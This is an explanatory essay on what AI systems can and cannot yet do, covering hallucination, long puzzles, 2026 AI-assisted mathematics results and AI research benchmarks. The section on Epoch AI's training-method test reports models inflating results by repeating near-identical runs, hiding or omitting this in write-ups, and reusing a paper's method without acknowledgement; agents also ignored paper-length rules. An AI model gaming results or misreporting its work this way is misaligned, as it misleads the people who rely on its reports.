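Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape this ceiling, because each step is still limited and the models can't write enough tokens. Their first reason overlooks that many limited steps can together solve a large problem. Someone doing long multiplication on paper multiplies only two digits at a time, but can multiply numbers of any size. Their second reason is sound for some tasks, but it depends on how many tokens a developer is willing to pay for. They also concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and running one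 model many times is not very different.

Their example of checking is the travelling salesperson problem. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they say, a model would have to compare it with about 10¹⁷ others. That number assumes the model uses no shortcuts, and without shortcuts a person couldn't check the route either. A method from 1962 needs only about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million, which a laptop can do in seconds.

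### Must language models make things up?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli tried to prove that today's methods must have a ceiling. They used the same kind of diagonal argument as Turing, choosing the "correct" answers so that every possible language model gets at least one question wrong.

The proof is valid, but it applies to every computer program, and to people too if brains are computers. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, since it accepts only the correct answer. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier theory by Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala has a similarly odd definition of a "fact" as anything that the source of the training documents might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a new and true theorem.

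Being wrong about infinitely many questions may not matter much. A calculator that failed on every number with more than a billion digits would get infinitely many sums wrong, but its users would be unlikely to notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility proofs but argues that enough good training data can make the errors as rare as you like.

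Language models hallucinate when answering ordinary questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, attributes this to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from its regularities, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only this stage will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

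The second cause is the way developers score models afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues suggest announcing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. At 60 per cent confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" is the better response. At 90 per cent, the expected score is 0.9 − (0.1 × 3) = 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

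"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination isn't inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

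The rate excludes correct answers. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, 120 wrong and 20 partly right, and declines to answer the other 160. Its rate is 120 out of the 300 questions it didn't get fully right, or 40 per cent, although it got only 12 per cent of all the questions wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8 per cent, and a program that always declined to answer would score zero.

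A high hallucination rate also doesn't mean that most answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have got about 12 per cent wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 per cent of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is roughly 12 ÷ 21, or 57 per cent.

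Hallucination rates used to be higher. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent with the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company revised the questions the following month, so older and newer rates are only roughly comparable.

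The limit that hallucination places on models has therefore moved. No theorem requires a rate of 59 per cent for one company's model and 4 per cent for another's. The gap probably comes from how the companies train their models to handle uncertainty, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. Models can also look facts up, but this test measures only memory.

### Puzzles that get too hard

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets hard enough. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

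Apple's researchers compared reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, with similar models that don't. On easy puzzles, the plain models did as well or better. The chain of thought helped on medium puzzles, and both kinds of model scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write shorter chains, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

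The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who thanks the AI model Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models lost marks for not solving them. Some answers were also too long for the models to write. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move, but the models could write only 64,000. Lawsen thinks asking for a short program that prints the moves would be a fairer test of whether a model understands the puzzle.

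Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles and the longest answers. But the models had already failed by ten discs, where the full solution takes only about 10,000 tokens. A likelier reason is that a small chance of error on each move adds up. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right has a 36 per cent chance of making all 1,023 moves of the ten-disc puzzle without a mistake. For the 32,767 moves of the fifteen-disc puzzle, the chance is less than one in a hundred trillion.

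Yann LeCun has used this argument against language models in general. He says that if each token has some small chance of taking the answer off course, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. That assumes the model can't notice and correct a mistake.

In November 2026, Lee tested this on ten newer models. He gave each one five lists of 1,000 room swaps and told it not to run code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five right. Sonnet typically wrote about 27,700 tokens of reasoning per list. A model that writes that much has an even chance of success only if it makes a fatal error no more than once in 40,000 tokens on average, so LeCun's argument doesn't rule out long, exact reasoning.

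Five of the ten models solved at most one list, so the collapse hasn't disappeared. On a harder benchmark, where up to 16 values keep changing places in a text of about 32,000 tokens, GPT-6 Sol solved none of 30 problems on its own. It solved one when Lee allowed it more effort and four times as many tokens, and 27 when it could write a program. Lee also tested his own company's method, in which a model only reads each swap and a separate program keeps track of the rooms. He tried this method at every length with seven models, and all seven got every 1,000-swap list right.

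The best models can now follow about as many steps without a mistake as the ten-disc puzzle requires, though following a list of swaps is easier than choosing the moves. The point at which models collapse has moved, and for puzzles that a short program can solve, developers have bypassed it by letting models use one.

### Learning from text instead of experience

LeCun's main objection to language models is that they learn from text, which leaves out most of what people know about the world. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to

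16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

more than fifty times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text in a large model's training data at the time. Much of what the child sees is repetitive, however, and children who are born blind still learn to reason. The amount of visual data can't be what matters most.

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave an example of something he said text couldn't teach. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could say what would happen to the object.

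This doesn't refute his wider argument, because answering a question about a table is much easier than planning how to clear one. He wants machines to learn a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the machine did something else. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that this model should predict only the important features of a scene. A driver, for example, needs to know whether the car ahead will brake, but not how each leaf on the trees will move.

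Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, thinks language models learn the wrong thing. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. A model trained this way has no goal in the world, he argued, so nothing that happens can show it that it was wrong. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with David Silver, argues that a machine trained to imitate the physicists of 300 years ago would have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics. To get beyond Newton, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and learn from the results.

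This is a good argument against pure imitation, but developers now use reinforcement learning as well. Silver and Sutton themselves mention a system that went beyond the human examples it learned from. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and then produced 100 million more by trial and error.

Developers have also gotten around part of LeCun's objection by training models on images as well as text. It is still unclear whether language models can learn to plan in the physical world as well as people do, or whether that will require a different design.

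LeCun and Sutton object to today's methods, but neither thinks people will stay ahead. LeCun has said he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people in every field, and Sutton considers it inevitable that digital intelligence or enhanced humans will succeed us.

Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn on the job has held up best. An accountant's hundredth tax return is usually better than the first, because the accountant has learned from the previous 99. A language model normally does its hundredth with the same parameters as its first, so it can use lessons from the earlier returns only if they are in notes it can read.

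## At which intellectual tasks do machines now beat the best people?

AI models have solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, even though the models can't learn as they work. Machines surpassed the best chess and Go players years ago, but games are narrow and have fixed rules. Famous open problems in mathematics are a better test because the training data can't contain a known answer and the best people have already tried and failed to find one.

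In 2026 AI systems settled at least five such problems:

| Problem | Open since | Settled | What AI found | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May | A counterexample | Nine mathematicians read the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July | A counterexample in three dimensions | Direct calculation |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 1930s | September | Proof that the equations can break down | Lean |
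| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | October | A proof | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | A proof | Lean |

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

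A finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, a point is one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and from those three steps one way and four steps the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 neighbours, or about 6n pairs. A spacing of 1/√1105 gives 32 neighbours, because 1105 is the sum of two squares in four different ways. As n grows, the best grid has more neighbours per point, but the number rises extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

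Most experts believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it by finding arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof.

It starts by treating the points of a grid as complex numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length one and corresponds to the earlier neighbour, three steps one way and four the other. Each prime that splits like this gives each point neighbours in new directions.

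A grid gets more neighbours by using more primes in one number system. The model's main new idea was to use ever larger number systems, in which the same prime splits into more and more pairs of factors. Either factor in a pair can go on top of the fraction, so f pairs allow 2^f fractions. Not all of them are usable, but mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to build systems that keep the losses under control. The points lie in many dimensions, and the last step projects them onto a plane while preserving the unit distances. The number of points also grows exponentially with f, so the number of neighbours is a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős had thought was impossible.

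The improvement is tiny. In the simplified proof, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^δ doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. It still disproves the conjecture, which was that no such δ exists.

According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. One of the nine mathematicians, Will Sawin, noticed that a single prime is enough. The model had used several, which took a more delicate argument to control. Even so, *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) cites the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, as saying he would have recommended the result without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal. It adds that OpenAI built the model for general reasoning, not for mathematics.

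Thomas Bloom runs a website on Erdős's problems and had publicly criticized an earlier OpenAI claim about them. He thought the model succeeded because it kept exploring directions that people would have considered a waste of time. Even the abridged record of its reasoning is more than 75,000 words long, Nan Boyi (2026) reported for The Paper, a Chinese news site.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln n for every n from 2 to a million gives an estimate of 78,627 primes below a million. The actual count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and as the numbers get bigger, the maximum error grows only a little faster than their square root.

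Bernhard Riemann expressed this in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives the standard statement, that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimated count of primes up to x, and the wave's size grows like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. A zero to the right of the line would therefore produce errors that eventually become much larger than the square root of x.

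On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints part of Alpöge's account. The argument builds on Stepanov's proof of an analogous hypothesis about the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a function with a zero at every solution and made each zero count many times over. A function of limited complexity has a limited number of zeros, so there can't be many solutions. This method is hard to adapt to ordinary whole numbers because there is no obvious way to make a zero count more than once.

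Alpöge saw that two ideas from a simpler problem might work, and led Claude to the right setting. "Then Claude began to leave me in awe," he wrote. He was most struck by its suggestion to form a long chain of "theta lifts", a standard operation in number theory. When the numbers in question go up to X, the chain has √X links. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result related to Stepanov's argument, to 16 November.

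Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and Claude did most of the technical work at the end. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper, before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

### How to check 17 million lines

Nobody could read a proof that long, but a computer can check it, and people need to trust only the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies four things:

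1. The statement is right. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. The proof is of that statement and not of something similar. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false one.

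The first and third checks matter most to a sceptic. A computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth as long. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers, and all accepted it.

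Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they are still working out why and do not yet have a proof that people can read. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function. His draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements but proves none of them outright.

Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Mowshowitz reports that the forecasting site Metaculus was predicting about 2035 just before the announcement. This is probably a reason to be less confident in predictions that a task will stay beyond machines for decades.

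### Fluids in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down because some quantity grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that a singularity can form, along with a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 AI agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. They used about 130 billion tokens, according to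 the OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. That would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.

People contributed more to this result than those 88 hours suggest. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. Knowing that a problem can be solved is a big help, because you can then keep going when every approach seems to fail.

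Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI replied publicly that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the pair's work, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. In November, Williams reports, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. The unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can do without help, because the model produced the mathematics in one attempt.

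### Theorems about computing

In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, a release that mathematicians now call "The Drop". Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) discusses the most important ones for computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best answer to a hard problem.

Suppose you want to divide a school into two teams so that as many pairs of enemies as possible end up on opposite sides. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard too. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the machine's proof invents a completely new construction.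 The theorem limits machines and people alike.

OpenAI's models also improved the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard method has taken about n log n operations for n measurements. The algorithms that OpenAI published in October needed very slightly fewer. On 24 November OpenAI proved that, in the standard theoretical model, about n√(log n) operations are enough and no method can use fewer, as Maier reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026). Ignoring constant factors, a million measurements would take about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million. Constant factors can be large, though, so the new method may not be faster in practice.

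### How long a task can a model finish?

Software is the other field in which models do especially well. To measure progress, the research organization METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people need, at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a time horizon of twenty hours might usually finish one-hour tasks but rarely finish hundred-hour ones.

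In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The rise over those twenty months equals a doubling every 4.2 months, but METR measured the later figure on new and harder tasks.

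A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks that take people that long, and all of those tasks have answers that a program can check. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for three working days. METR also compared models with people directly on coding and optimization tasks. It found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, though those people weren't necessarily the best in the world.

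The benefit of speed is clearer in formal verification, which means proving that a program has some property instead of testing for it. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. A proof covers every input, but writing one used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

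In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. In one example from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

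The 123 proofs don't amount to 123 times the work on seL4, because each covers only certain properties, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Even so, Claude outperformed people in one way, by doing work that experts could do but hardly ever had time for.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Long Phan and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be the hardest broad academic test for AI. Specialists in many subjects wrote questions with short or multiple-choice answers, and the organizers kept only those that leading models got wrong. This guaranteed low scores at first, and the best model got 8 per cent in early 2025. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 got 74.2 per cent using tools.

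No single person could come close to that score, since the questions range from ancient languages to advanced physics. But whoever wrote each question knew its answer, so the question writers together, each answering only their own, would get nearly everything right. The exam shows that a machine can answer more questions across these subjects than any individual can, but it doesn't show that the machine beats specialists in their own fields.

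### Why checkable answers help

Machines' clearest wins are on problems where people can check an answer without having to find it themselves. The Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial formula for moving points in space stretches or shrinks volume by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial formula can undo it. A formula that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture, because nothing can undo it. An AI model called Fable helped find one. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

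Checking answers helps in training, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. It also helps with problems that a model usually gets wrong. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a solution, and a checker can pick it out. This doesn't work for a question such as whether to merge two companies, because there is no reliable way to choose among 10,000 opinions.

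Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof will "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still struggle to plan a wedding.

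The evidence so far doesn't decide between them, and it is biased toward fields where wins are easier to demonstrate. If an AI system wrote the world's best business plan, nobody could prove that it was the best. The check doesn't have to be automatic, since nine people checked the unit distance proof by reading it.

Another worry is that AI companies may announce results only on the famous problems that suit their models. As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's greatest mathematical successes as answers to problems posed by one man, Erdős. Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had been naming it for decades as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. This is a strong reply, because AI companies had no control over which problem people named in advance.

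### Do machines only recombine what they were given?

Results from 2026, such as the first counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, show that language models can do more than repeat or paraphrase what people have already written. This refutes one reading of the common complaint that the models only rearrange their training data. Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything".

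A more careful critic could say that models only combine existing ideas. The unit distance proof fits this description fairly well. Alon and colleagues trace its main ingredients to earlier work, including a way of finding suitable elements in a number system and a theorem that guarantees the infinite sequence of systems. Mathematicians had already used such sequences to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Looking for counterexamples in these systems wasn't entirely new either, but nobody had combined these ideas. The model's chain of thought includes the suggestion that the enormous complexity of some arrangements might be useful instead of a nuisance, followed by the conclusion, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

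Another model could also find the combination. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the same problem without internet access, so it couldn't look up the solution. After 15 rounds of exploration, it drafted a 22-page argument with the same central structure as OpenAI's. The researchers started this run after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew that the problem was worth the effort.

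Combining old ideas is a large part of what mathematicians do. Tao said in March 2026 that people value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. The unit distance proof connected separate fields. If a field has 10,000 known techniques, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five of them, and nearly all the choices are useless. Critics who say that models "only recombine" overlook the skill it takes to find a combination that works. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof suggests that models can also invent constructions of their own.

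These results don't show whether machines can decide which questions are worth asking. People posed all five problems in the table, and in most cases others had spent decades explaining why the answer would matter.

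## What can current systems still not do as well as people?

Language models still state falsehoods as fact and need far more words than a child does to learn a language. They also do worse than people at some kinds of work, and the best-studied example is research on AI. A researcher has to choose an approach, notice when it isn't working and decide when the answer is good enough, often with nothing to check it against. Several groups gave this kind of work to leading models in the second half of 2026.

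### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch cut them off from the internet. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, equivalent to one chip running for four months, to find a method that beat a strong existing one.

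Sol's method, apparently copied from older ones, achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain after a similar running time. On a more generous assessment, the figure is 35 per cent, but Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Human researchers sometimes do this too, but anyone who delegates research to such a model has to check all of it, which uses up much of the time saved.

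GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, both seemed to have memorized details of the SDPO paper, but neither matched the original method's performance. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when Epoch gave it the paper to read. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with a good idea and implementing one.

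The comparison sets a high standard for the models because SDPO is a method that worked. People try many ideas that fail and never publish them, and a typical researcher with the same GPU time probably wouldn't have invented SDPO either. The models did worse than a successful human team, but they may not have done worse than most researchers.

### Research without a score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent questions from two unpublished papers and asked people who had worked on those papers to grade its answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and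 GPU time for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top AI conference.

The papers got a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators had given a median probability of 30 per cent that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

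The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing servers without help. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. Kirgis and colleagues report that one agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Each agent could send its drafts to a second AI agent for review, but the reviewer never accepted one. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. They also ignored explicit rules about the paper's length, according to the team's account in AI as Normal Technology.

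Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The human researchers had also spent months on their questions, and nobody tested what a human team could do in six days. But the deadline can't be the main problem if an agent stops exploring after five hours. Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

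Agents do much better when they have a number to improve. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the task was to train a network to recognize small photographs with 94 per cent accuracy, as fast as possible on one chip. The agent can see after every change whether training got faster, and Fable 5 came out ahead. Kirgis and colleagues list other tasks of this kind on which agents have beaten human experts. A question about personas gives the agent no number to improve, so it has to judge for itself whether it is making progress.

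### Routine research at OpenAI

Most research consists of smaller jobs, such as fixing a program or running one more experiment. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents finish jobs of this size without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
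|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents do much better at some types of job than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Some of the improvement since March may be due to how people used the systems, since the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have learned which jobs are worth handing over.

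These figures seem low next to the time horizons of up to 27 hours that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This is probably because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an answer a program can check, whereas a job inside a company often depends on things that colleagues know but nobody has written down.

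The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the study criticized the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped to produce key insights about the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

The Rundown AI also describes a different measure, from Anthropic. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution, but the ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

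Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### A record race with an old technique

A contest in mathematics may show whether AI can come up with new concepts. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are each a whole number or a fraction. One is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve there crosses it again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another such point. Repeating such steps produces infinitely many more.

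On this curve, one starting point is enough to produce every solution. Other curves need several independent starting points. The number needed is the curve's rank, leaving aside some solutions that only lead back to themselves. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

| Year | Rank at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| August 2026 | 30, then 31 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
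| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Elkies's technique is to start with a family of curves that all have rank at least 17, then search the family for curves with extra points. The search that set the 2024 record used the same family as in 2006 and found 12 extra points on one curve, according to Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024).

Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed only days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* dates its two curves to 20 and 23 August. The October curve is easy to verify, because Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent points on it.

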